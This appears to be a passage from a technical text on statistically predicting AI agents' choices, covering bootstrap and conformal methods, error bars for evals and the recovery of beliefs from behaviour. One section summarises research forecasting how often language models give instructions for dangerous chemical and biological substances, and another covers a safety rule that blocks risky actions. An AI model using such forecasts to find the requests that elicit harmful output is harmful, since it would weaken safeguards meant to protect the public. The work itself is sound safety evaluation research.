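An observer without the agent's records may still assume approximate grounding. Bellot and colleagues define this using a measure of distance between distributions and a limit δ. For every action, the distribution of outcomes that the agent expects must lie within δ of the true one. The observer then considers every set of beliefs that the limit allows and looks for the lowest *preference gap*, the amount by which the agent values one action above another. If the lowest gap is above zero, the agent must prefer the first action.

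Bellot and colleagues suggest searching the allowed beliefs by drawing candidates from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the true probabilities. The observer discards any candidate too far from those probabilities and keeps the lowest gap among the rest.

They try this on their medical agent, whose patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In training, 40 percent of patients already had that blood pressure. The first treatment worked for all of these patients and the second for half, which gives the first an advantage of 0.2 averaged over the whole population. The data do not show how the other 60 percent would respond once the drug changed their blood pressure. The agent might believe that the first treatment would fail all of them and the second would cure them all, which would make the first treatment's overall advantage 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. In the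 opposite case, the second treatment's advantage would be −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Since either treatment's advantage could be negative, the observer cannot rule out either choice, even for a perfectly grounded agent.

With the total variation distance limited to 0.1, the lowest gaps Bellot and colleagues found were −0.55 and −0.88. The true minimums are −0.6 and −0.9, which the search missed because random candidates rarely reach the most extreme beliefs the limit allows. A random search can therefore make an agent look more predictable than it is.

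Under the same assumption, the answer is simpler when the environment has not changed, because the minimum gap is then the true gap minus 2δ. The observer can therefore predict the choice if δ is less than half the action gap, which is also the threshold for a plug-in agent's errors. For example, the two treatments' success rates in training were 0.6 and 0.4, so if δ is 0.1, the agent could believe that both are 0.5, and the minimum gap is zero.

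A limit on errors in the overall distribution allows larger errors within a subgroup. Suppose the medical agent can see each patient's blood pressure. For the 40 percent with the blood pressure described above, the two treatments' success rates are 1 and 0.5. An overall error of 0.1, concentrated in this group, changes a success rate there by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the agent may believe that both rates are 0.75. For the other 60 percent, each treatment works for exactly one patient in three, so any limit above zero allows the agent to prefer either treatment.

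In the clinic with treatments A and B, δ must be below 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3,500 patients per treatment to guarantee this for both treatments with 95 percent confidence, although about 530 per treatment are enough for 95 percent of plug-in agents to choose A. The guarantee requires more patients because the inequality is loose and because the guarantee also covers the case in which both errors favour B. Approximate grounding also gives no probabilities, so if the limit allows both choices, the observer learns nothing about which is more likely.

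Bellot and colleagues allow for an agent that notices only differences in value larger than some amount λ. The minimum gap must then exceed λ rather than zero.

### Simulating the agent's training

An observer who wants a probability can simulate how the agent learned:

1. Start with a prior over the recovery rates and update it on the observer's own data.
2. Draw a pair of rates from the posterior.
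3. Generate an artificial training set of the same size as the agent's, using those rates.
4. Apply the agent's rule to this training set and note which treatment it chooses.

After a few thousand repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the share of runs that end in A is the predicted probability that the agent gives A.

Suppose the observer and the agent have separate samples of 200 patients per treatment, and A leads by 0.05 in the observer's sample. With a prior that favours no particular rates, the posterior probability that A is the better treatment is about 84 percent. The predicted probability that the agent gives A is only 76 percent, because A could be better and still trail in the agent's sample. The prediction includes chance error from both samples, so the spread of the simulated leads is √2 times what it would be if the observer knew the true rates.

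The method requires the observer to know the agent's rule, how many records it had, and how those records were collected. If the observer knows the true rates but thinks an agent with 50 records per treatment had 1,000, the observer will predict A with 99 percent confidence but be right 69 percent of the time. A poor prior also causes errors, especially if the observer has little data.

### The bootstrap and exact ties

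The bootstrap needs no prior. The observer draws n records at random from a sample of n, putting each one back before drawing the next, and applies the agent's rule to the result. Repeating this many times gives the share of resamples in which A wins. The idea is that drawing from the sample imitates drawing from the population.

When the agent and the observer have separate samples of 200 patients per treatment, the bootstrap is more confident than the simulation:

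| A's lead in the observer's sample | Bootstrap probability of A | Simulated probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 76% |
| 0.10 | 98% | 92% |

The bootstrap treats the observed lead as the true one and varies only the sampling error. This can be badly misleading in small samples. If an observer resamples the unlucky clinic's forty records, A comes out ahead in about 26 percent of the resamples, but new agents trained on fresh samples of that size would choose A 63 percent of the time.

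More data do not fix this problem if the treatments are exactly tied. Let s again be the standard error of the difference between the recorded shares. At a tie, A's observed lead is roughly s × Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. The resampled leads are centred on that value with a standard deviation of s, so A leads in a share Φ(Z) of the resamples. For any u between 0 and 1, the chance that Φ(Z) is at most u is the chance that Z is at most Φ⁻¹(u), which is u. The bootstrap probability is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size. The right answer is one half, but one observer in ten will get a probability below 5 percent or above 95 percent.

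*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) proves a more general result about rankings of any fixed number of options. The remedy it proposes is to draw resamples of only m records, where m grows with n but m/n approaches zero. With 10,000 patients per treatment, an exact tie and m = 100, the bootstrap probability falls between 42 and 58 percent about 95 percent of the time.

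However, small resamples also make real differences harder to detect. With 1,000 patients per treatment and an observed lead equal to the true 0.05, resamples of 100 give A a probability of only 76 percent, whereas an agent with 1,000 records per treatment chooses A 99 percent of the time. Hall and Miller show that, under certain conditions, the best m grows in proportion to the square root of n, but the constant is hard to estimate. Their remedy can also fail if the true gap is about as large as its standard error, as in the clinic with 200 patients per treatment, where the gap is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.049.

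### Retraining the agent

Formulas like these are rarely available for a neural network, but the observer can repeat the training procedure with new data each time. The share of the resulting agents that choose A estimates how often an agent trained this way would choose it.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks to sort molecules and materials into two classes. For each of nine data sets, they trained the networks on ten bootstrap samples of the same training examples, which numbered from 304 to 4,658 depending on the data set. The test examples came from the same source as the training data. On average, two networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 percent of individual test examples. Overall accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same while many individual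 choices change, because new errors replace old ones.

In the three data sets with the most uneven classes, disagreement was two to four times as common for the rarer class. More data reduced disagreement only modestly. In one data set, increasing the training pool from 200 to 968 molecules lowered it from 18.2 to 16.1 percent, though not steadily.

These figures may understate how often networks trained on fresh data would disagree on close calls. When the clinic's two treatments are exactly tied, two agents with separate samples disagree half the time, but two bootstrap retrainings disagree only a third of the time on average, because both resample the same original data, in which one treatment already leads by chance. The two rates converge quickly as the gap between the treatments grows. At the clinic's gap of 0.05, with 200 patients per treatment, the rate is 26 percent for separate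 samples and 25 percent for bootstrap retrainings.

Retraining can also show where an agent's choice is uncertain. Prastalo and Jablonka trained one extra network and ranked the test examples by how much its predictions differed from the first network's. The top 30 percent of this ranking accounted for 48 to 83 percent of all changes among ten retrainings.

#### New data or new random numbers

Two networks trained on the same records can also differ because of their *seeds*, the numbers that determine their random starting values and the order of their data. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) compared the effects of new data and new seeds by training each type of model 100 times to estimate simulated patients' risk of a bad outcome. The table shows the width of the range containing the middle 95 percent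 of estimates for a patient whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5, close to the threshold for treatment.

| Model | New data, 500 patients | New data, 5,000 patients | New seeds only, 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

All three had nearly the same accuracy. With ten times as much data, the ranges shrank by a factor of about three, as the square-root rule for standard errors predicts. In these figures, the effect of seeds is a little over a quarter as large as that of new data, though Miller and Blume call the two comparable.

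The treatment decision changed mostly for patients near the threshold. In real data on deaths after heart attacks, the networks' estimates varied most for high-risk patients, but the threshold was only about 0.07, so much of that variation did not affect the decision.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model by current standards, five times on each of several tasks, using different seeds. Two runs gave the same answer for 98 percent of examples when judging whether a film review is positive, 95 percent of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, and only 68 percent of the questions in COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

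When there are two possible answers, two models can agree half the time by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025), a comparison of fifty pretraining runs of language models, therefore measures agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance agreement is one half, kappa is 0.96 for the film reviews and 0.35 for COPA.

#### When a copy predicts better than the truth

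In the clinic, the true rates predict an agent's choice better than a second agent's choice does. The reverse can be true of trained networks. RoBERTa answered 85 percent of the BoolQ questions correctly, so the correct answers predicted its answers 85 percent of the time. Another run's answers predicted them 95 percent of the time, because the two runs made the same mistake on about 12 percent of the questions. On COPA, the correct answers were the better predictor, at 73 percent compared with 68 percent for another run's answers.

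In all nine of Prastalo and Jablonka's data sets, another retrained network predicted a network's answers better than the correct labels did. The networks shared the limitations of their common design and had learned from overlapping records. An observer can learn more about an agent from a retrained copy when fewer of the agent's errors come from its particular training sample or random seed.

#### How many runs

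Predictions based on a few retrainings are imprecise. A clinic agent with 200 records per treatment has a 16 percent chance of giving B, yet there is a 43 percent chance that five such agents would all give A. Estimates of the variation between runs are also imprecise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model trained to reason in Greek had scores with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points across three seeds. With only three runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for this standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7 points. The model's reasoning language was far more stable than its scores, as it reasoned in Greek every time with every seed.

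If a model picks its answers partly at random, two runs may also disagree for that reason alone. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines sets of prompts grouped by difficulty, using 32 sampled answers per prompt. Sets from independently trained models shared 75 percent of the prompts that appeared in either set. Sets from two tests of the same model, with no retraining, shared 80 percent. Repeating the test therefore produced about 81 percent as much disagreement as the apparent disagreement between training runs. An observer needs to test each model repeatedly before attributing a difference to training.

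### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task. An observer can measure uncertainty by the spread of the models' answers, or a designer can build an agent that acts on their average. In a *deep ensemble*, the models are neural networks trained on the same data with different random seeds.

This is a good way to predict a network's choice if the observer has its training data but doesn't know its seed. But, as with planners that use several models, it does not reveal errors that come from the shared data. For example, ten counting agents trained on the unlucky clinic's records would all give B.

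Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample changed the disagreement between retrainings by less than 1 percentage point in eight of the nine data sets. *Bagging*, which trains each network on a different bootstrap sample and averages the results, reduced the disagreement by 40 to 54 percent.

But some of the benefit of bagging may come from how it was tested. Both ensembles drew their samples from the same pool of records, so adding networks makes the ensembles more alike even if the pool is unrepresentative. Averaging five independent estimates reduces their spread by 55 percent, close to the top of the observed range. In the clinic, averaging many bootstrap estimates gives back the original estimate, so two bagged agents with separate samples of 200 patients per treatment would still disagree about 26 percent of the time.

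### Sets that contain the choice

*Conformal prediction* turns a forecast into a set of actions that contains the agent's actual choice with a stated probability. The observer needs a forecast that gives a probability to each action, and n past situations with known choices that played no part in building the forecast. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each past situation, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the forecast gave to the agent's actual choice.
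2. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as a threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. In a new situation, include every action whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The resulting *prediction set* contains the agent's choice with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the forecast is poor, as long as the past and new situations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Under this condition, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1).

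Suppose the observer has 99 past choices and wants 90 percent coverage. If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set includes every treatment with a forecast probability of at least 0.30. A forecast of 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B gives a set containing only A. A forecast of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B gives a set containing both treatments, which is certain to include the agent's choice but does not help the observer predict it.

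To predict the choice of an agent that has not yet been trained, the observer needs past choices from separately trained agents, because the current agent's choices are not exchangeable with the new agent's. Coverage of 95 percent requires at least 19 such choices. In the clinic with 200 patients per treatment, where 16 percent of agents give B, a 95 percent prediction set will usually have to contain both treatments. With 1,000 patients per treatment, A alone is usually enough.

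The coverage is an average over situations, so the sets can fail badly for a small group. If 1 percent of the patients have a blood disorder, a method with 90 percent coverage overall could give the wrong prediction for every one of them.

Zhu and colleagues use the same ranking argument to bound errors in an agent's model of the world. For each of n past comparisons between two behaviours, they measure how far the model misjudged the difference in value, then subtract a prediction of that error. They add the kth smallest result to the predicted error for a new comparison, which gives a bound that the new error exceeds with probability at most α. An observer could use this bound in place of the limit in approximate grounding. If the true difference between two actions is larger than the bound, an agent whose error stays within the bound will rank them correctly. Among counting agents with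 1,000 patients per treatment, about 90 percent misjudge the difference between A and B by less than 0.036. This is smaller than the true gap, so the observer can predict A. With 200 patients per treatment, the figure is 0.081, which is too large to support that prediction.

### The worst theory that remains plausible

Averaging over theories can hide a serious risk if the true theory currently has a low posterior probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes judging an action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. The paper uses this method to bound the probability that an action causes harm, but it works for any yes-or-no event to which each theory assigns a probability, including "the agent gives B".

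The observer starts with a finite or countable list of theories and gives each a prior probability. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the observer picks the theory with the highest product of its posterior probability and the probability it gives to the event. Bengio and colleagues prove that, once there are enough data, this theory gives the event at least its true probability. Their theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

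They also give a bound that holds from the start and doesn't need independent data. As data arrive, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

The observer ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a list of those whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it is on the list, the event's true probability is at most the highest probability that any listed theory assigns to the event.

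To apply this to the clinic, let each theory be a pair of recovery rates in whole percentages from 0 to 100. That makes 10,201 theories, all with the same prior. Suppose the observer and the agent have separate samples of 1,000 patients per treatment, and that the observer's recorded shares happen to equal the true rates. With δ at 5 percent, the four methods give these probabilities that the agent will choose B:

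| Method | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| Calculation from the true rates | 1.2% |
| Posterior simulation | 5.5% |
| Bound for independent data | at most 18% |
| Bound for any data | at most 96% |

The last bound is so high because the list still includes theories in which B is four percentage points better than A. The observer would need about 4,100 patients per treatment to exclude every theory in which B is at least as good as A.

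Both bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. A continuous prior gives every exact pair of rates a probability of zero, which is why the example uses whole percentages. But if A's true rate were 60.5 percent, the true theory would be missing from the list. With independent data, the posterior would concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, and the guarantee would no longer cover events that only the true theory makes likely. A finer grid reduces this problem but also lowers each theory's prior, so the observer must choose a smaller α and keep more theories. Because the observer doesn't know which theory is true, it must also assume a minimum for the true theory's prior.

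Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on an agent that chose among ten actions and "died" if a reward was too high. The hidden values that determined the rewards had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely in advance, so the true one always had a positive prior. A safety rule blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing death exceeded a limit. When α was close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent often died when α was close to 1, because the rule blocked few actions. Values in between gave results similar to averaging over the posterior.

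Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an unsolved problem, along with the amount of computation needed to calculate posteriors and search for the most pessimistic plausible theory. If a neural network does these calculations, its errors can also invalidate the bound.

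## Predicting the choice from observed behaviour

Often an observer can't see the agent's records or retrain it, and can only watch what it does. Suppose a clinic's agent treats many kinds of patient, giving treatment A to some and B to others. An observer has watched it treat 20 patients and give B to three of them, and wants to know how often it gives B in general. The observed share is 15 percent, but this estimate has its own error.

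### Intervals for an observed frequency

The *exact binomial interval*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, contains every rate that fits the observations reasonably well. For three B's among 20 patients, the 95 percent interval runs from 3.2 to 37.9 percent. At the lower rate, three or more B's would occur 2.5 percent of the time; at the upper rate, three or fewer would occur 2.5 percent of the time. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95 percent of intervals computed this way contain it.

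If the agent has not given B in n independent cases, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of giving B is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no B is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 patients without a B, the observer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 1 percent. If the agent then treats 10,000 patients, as many as 100 of them might still get B. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 patients without a B.

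These intervals describe repeated runs of one trained agent on the same mix of situations, and the cases must be independent draws from that mix. If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, showing it one patient 300 times provides only one observation.

The intervals apply only to the trained agent that was observed, not to one from another training run. The simpler clinic agent, which learned from 200 records per treatment, gives everyone the same treatment. If it has given A to 300 patients, it will give A to the next 300. But an agent retrained on fresh records would have a 16 percent chance of giving everyone B. The 300 choices therefore count as a single observation when predicting what a newly trained agent will choose. At 95 percent confidence, one observation of A rules out only that fewer than 5 percent of such agents choose A.

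### Error bars for tests of language models

A language model's score on a set of test questions has the same kind of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. The model's randomness adds to the error. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for computing error bars, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) lists further sources of variation, including the agent's environment and the scoring procedure.

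The usual error bar is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed share because the true rate is unknown. This method relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it works for thousands of questions but makes error bars too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which uses a standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of from the observed share. The table applies these methods to the observer's 20 patients, and to a case in which none of the 20 got B.

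| Method | 3 of 20 got B | 0 of 20 got B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual error bar | −0.6% to 30.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact binomial | 3.2% to 37.9% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Wilson | 5.2% to 36.0% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Bayesian, with all rates equally likely at the start | 5.4% to 36.3% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

In the first case, the usual method gives an interval that includes negative rates, which are impossible. In the second, its interval has zero width, even though 20 patients are too few to determine the rate exactly.

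Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated confidence, while the exact interval was wider than it needed to be. The Bayesian intervals had an advantage over the Wilson interval because their prior matched the distribution of the simulated accuracies. An observer who wants a guarantee of at least the stated confidence for every possible rate may still prefer the exact interval.

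Test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. When a passage is hard for a model, the model tends to get several of these questions wrong. Anthropic recommends accounting for such groups when calculating standard errors, and has found that this can more than triple the standard errors on popular tests. If each group has m questions and any two results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 questions per passage and a correlation of 0.42, the standard error triples, and the average over 300 questions is only as precise as an average over about 33 independent ones.

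The same correction applies to the rule of three. If the 300 patients without a B came from 30 families, and the agent always treats members of one family alike, the observer has only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 1 to 9.5 percent.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual method's intervals had the wrong coverage when there were few questions, even when the method allowed for groups. They suggest using a Bayesian model that includes the groups. They also warn against relying on the total size of a benchmark that mixes different subtasks. FrontierMath, for example, had around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

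### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

The rule of three may give limits that are too loose for an agent that will act millions of times. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test requests, its rate of harmful answers could still be 0.3 percent, or 3,000 in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each request by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour being tested. This measure can distinguish between two requests that the model refuses every time in a small test, even though the probability of a harmful answer is one in a million for one and one in ten thousand for the other.

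Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the share of requests above a given score shrinks exponentially once the score is high enough. They therefore plot the logarithm of this share against the score for the ten most dangerous test requests, fit a straight line and extend it. The straight line implies that −ln p for the most dangerous of n requests shrinks as a power of n. For example, if the highest p is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, −ln p has shrunk by a third. It shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the predicted highest p is about 1 in 460 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

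They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

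The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test, and it depends heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest. An observer who sees only choices can rarely use it for very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly read such probabilities from the model's output probabilities, but estimating a probability of one in a million from the answers alone would take millions of answers to the same request.

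A harmful answer that is unlikely on any one request can also become likely over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

### Finding a belief from a switch point

The observed frequency of a choice predicts future choices only while the options and the mix of situations stay the same. To predict what the agent would do with a new option, the observer needs to know the beliefs behind its choices.

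The unlucky clinic's agent believes that B's recovery rate is 0.65. An observer who doesn't know this could offer the agent a choice between B and a new treatment, C, with its recovery rate printed on the label. If the agent trusts the label, it takes C when the printed rate is above 0.65 and B when it is below. The printed rate at which its choice switches is therefore the rate it believes B has. If every choice reflects this belief exactly, each offer can halve the range in which the belief must lie, so ten offers can narrow the range to a width of about 0.001.

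Levine describes a version that changes the patients instead of the options. A hidden condition determines which treatment works, and the observer controls the share α of patients who have it. Suppose the agent believes that A cures a share a of patients with the condition, B cures a share b of those without it, and neither cures anyone else. It then values A at αa and B at (1 − α)b. If it switches treatments at α = 0.4, the two values are equal there, so b is two thirds of a. The observer needs a second equation to find a and b separately.

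Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this idea into a theorem, which Levine explains. If the observer knows the agent's utilities, and the agent responds almost optimally to a large family of changes in its environment, then the agent's switch points determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. When the agent's regret is small, the error in this model is at most proportional to the regret.

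### Recovering beliefs from long goals

In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the observer learns about an environment by giving an agent goals that take many steps. In the clinic example, the agent must announce "low" or "high" and then give A to 100 patients. It succeeds if it said "low" and at most k of them recover, or "high" and more than k do. An agent that believes A cures 60 percent says "high" for every k up to 59 and "low" for every k from 60 up. The k at which its answer switches therefore reveals its belief to within about 0.01.

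The theorem assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change, and in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other. The agent sees the situation fully and does not choose at random. For every goal with up to n successive parts, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

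|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.60 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.073 when n is 101 and 0.023 when n is 1,001. To get both treatments' rates within half the action gap, the agent must be competent at goals with about 880 parts. The bound can be informative even for an agent that usually fails, since it is 0.069 when δ = 0.9 and n = 1,001.

The bound is weakest for rare outcomes. If a side effect has a probability of 0.001, the bound for n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without learning that the side effect exists.

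Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate results. When the clinic's agent gives A, its choice shows that it ranks A above B, but rates of 0.60 and 0.55 would explain that choice as well as rates of 0.06 and 0.05. The labelled treatment C avoids this problem by supplying a known probability for comparison.

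The theorem's procedure recovers the true probabilities because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. To predict an agent with false beliefs, the observer needs the agent's own probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure finds these if the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world. The observer then needs to assume only that the agent acts consistently on its beliefs, and does not need to assume grounding.

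The method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered probabilities still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

Several papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions or sharpen the bound. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gets an error of the order of (log n)/n using only goals that offer two alternative sequences of steps. It also covers agents that choose partly at random, for which the error again shrinks as 1/√n, provided that δ is below 1/2. A δ of 1/2 would admit an agent that tosses a coin between "low" and "high", because it always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing.

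Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, ask the agent to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 recoveries among n patients. The larger number is more likely exactly when the recovery rate is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so a perfect agent's switch point places the rate in an interval of width 1/(n + 1). For imperfect agents, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

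With 100 patients, P = 0.60 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.0075. The second term does not shrink as n grows, because neighbouring numbers of recoveries are almost equally likely. At a rate of 0.60, for example, 61 recoveries among 100 patients are 98.4 percent as likely as 60, so an agent with a δ of 0.02 may choose either.

Lu and colleagues also prove that an imperfect agent that acts only on its current situation and goal can't keep the same δ for goals of every length, so they certify one transition at a time. Their certificate needs the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent has learned something the observer already knows.

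*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent's average regret over the test goals be low, and it allows random choices. Its guarantee covers the average error over all transitions, so any single recovered probability may be far off.

These basic results assume that the observer can ask as many questions as necessary and get exact answers. For a random agent, an exact answer means the probability of each choice, but in practice the observer sees only one choice at a time. If an agent picks its preferred option 60 percent of the time, the observer needs about 65 repetitions to identify that option with 95 percent confidence. At 52 percent, the observer needs about 1,700. The observer has to look near the switch point, where choices tend to be most evenly split.

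Levine poses an open problem about Richens and Everitt's causal theorem, for environments with yes-or-no variables and known utilities. Each experiment returns one action sampled from the agent's policy. Levine asks how many experiments it takes to determine the causal graph and its probabilities to within a chosen error, and how this number depends on the agent's regret. Levine suggests starting with environments that have only two variables.

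### When beliefs and utilities trade off

An observer who doesn't know the agent's utilities has to infer them too. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, by Jeff Helzner, studies this problem with the *softmax choice model*. The agent chooses action i from those available with probability

P(i) = exp(αVᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(αVⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the action's expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs, and α is the agent's *sensitivity* to differences in expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest Vᵢ. If A's expected utility is 0.05 higher than B's, the agent chooses A 62 percent of the time when α is 10, 73 percent when α is 20, and 99.3 percent when α is 100. The plug-in agent is the limit as α goes to infinity.

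The choice probabilities depend only on α multiplied by the differences in value, so an agent with α = 20 and a difference of 0.05 behaves like one with α = 10 and a difference of 0.10. Helzner therefore fixes the scale by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and puts a prior on everything unknown. In 50 simulated data sets, the 90 percent intervals for α contained the true value 45 times, although they were wide when α was large.

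Beliefs and utilities were much harder to tell apart. Suppose treatment A never cures anyone completely but can bring partial recovery. An agent that gives partial recovery a probability of 0.8 and a utility of 0.5 values A at 0.40. So does an agent that gives it a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.8. If they also value the other treatments equally, the two agents choose alike. But if both learn that the probability is 0.9, the first will value A at 0.45 and the second at 0.72. The observer can predict their choices in familiar situations without separating beliefs from utilities, but must separate them to predict how the agents will respond to this news.

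Varied gambles with known odds would reveal the utilities if data were unlimited. If the agent prefers certain partial recovery to a 50 percent chance of full recovery, its utility for partial recovery is above 0.5, whatever it believes about A. In 100 simulated comparisons, Helzner replaced 25 of 50 ordinary choices with such gambles. This narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8 percent and did not detectably reduce the errors in the utilities or α. Doubling the ordinary choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in α by 27 percent.

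A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it, and *estimable* in practice if a realistic sample would determine it closely enough to be useful. With the gambles added, the utilities in this simulation were identifiable but hardly estimable. A better choice of gambles might help, but Helzner leaves that to future work. The theorems about recovering beliefs from switch points and long goals are also about identifiability, and do not establish how much an observer can learn from a few hundred choices.

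In Helzner's simulations, ten free numbers described the agent's beliefs, and the choices provided up to 14 independent comparisons. This made the beliefs identifiable, but they were still poorly estimated. In an application to real language models, the beliefs had 64 or 96 free numbers and the choices provided only 29 comparisons, so no number of choices from that design could have determined the beliefs.

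That application tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, on choosing which insurance claims to investigate and which gambles to take when the odds were partly unknown. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The table shows how each model's estimated sensitivity changed with temperature.

| Model | Task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval |
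|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | Gambles | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gambles | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 |

GPT-4o's α on the gambles fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. For two gambles whose values differ by 0.02, its chance of choosing the one it values more therefore falls from 90 to 74 percent.

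The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more in either direction, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The models wrote an assessment of each option before choosing, and a separate program turned these texts into numbers, which the method used to infer beliefs. The estimated α describes this whole process, so the experiment can't show whether temperature affected the assessments or the choices.

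### When actions do not follow beliefs

Knowing an agent's beliefs and utilities may not be enough to predict its choice. In their grid experiment, Okcu and colleagues decoded the beliefs of the language model gpt-oss-20b with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Separate probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open, and their combined outputs gave a probability for each of the task's 142 possible states. They estimated the values of these states by fitting a softmax model to the agent's moves.

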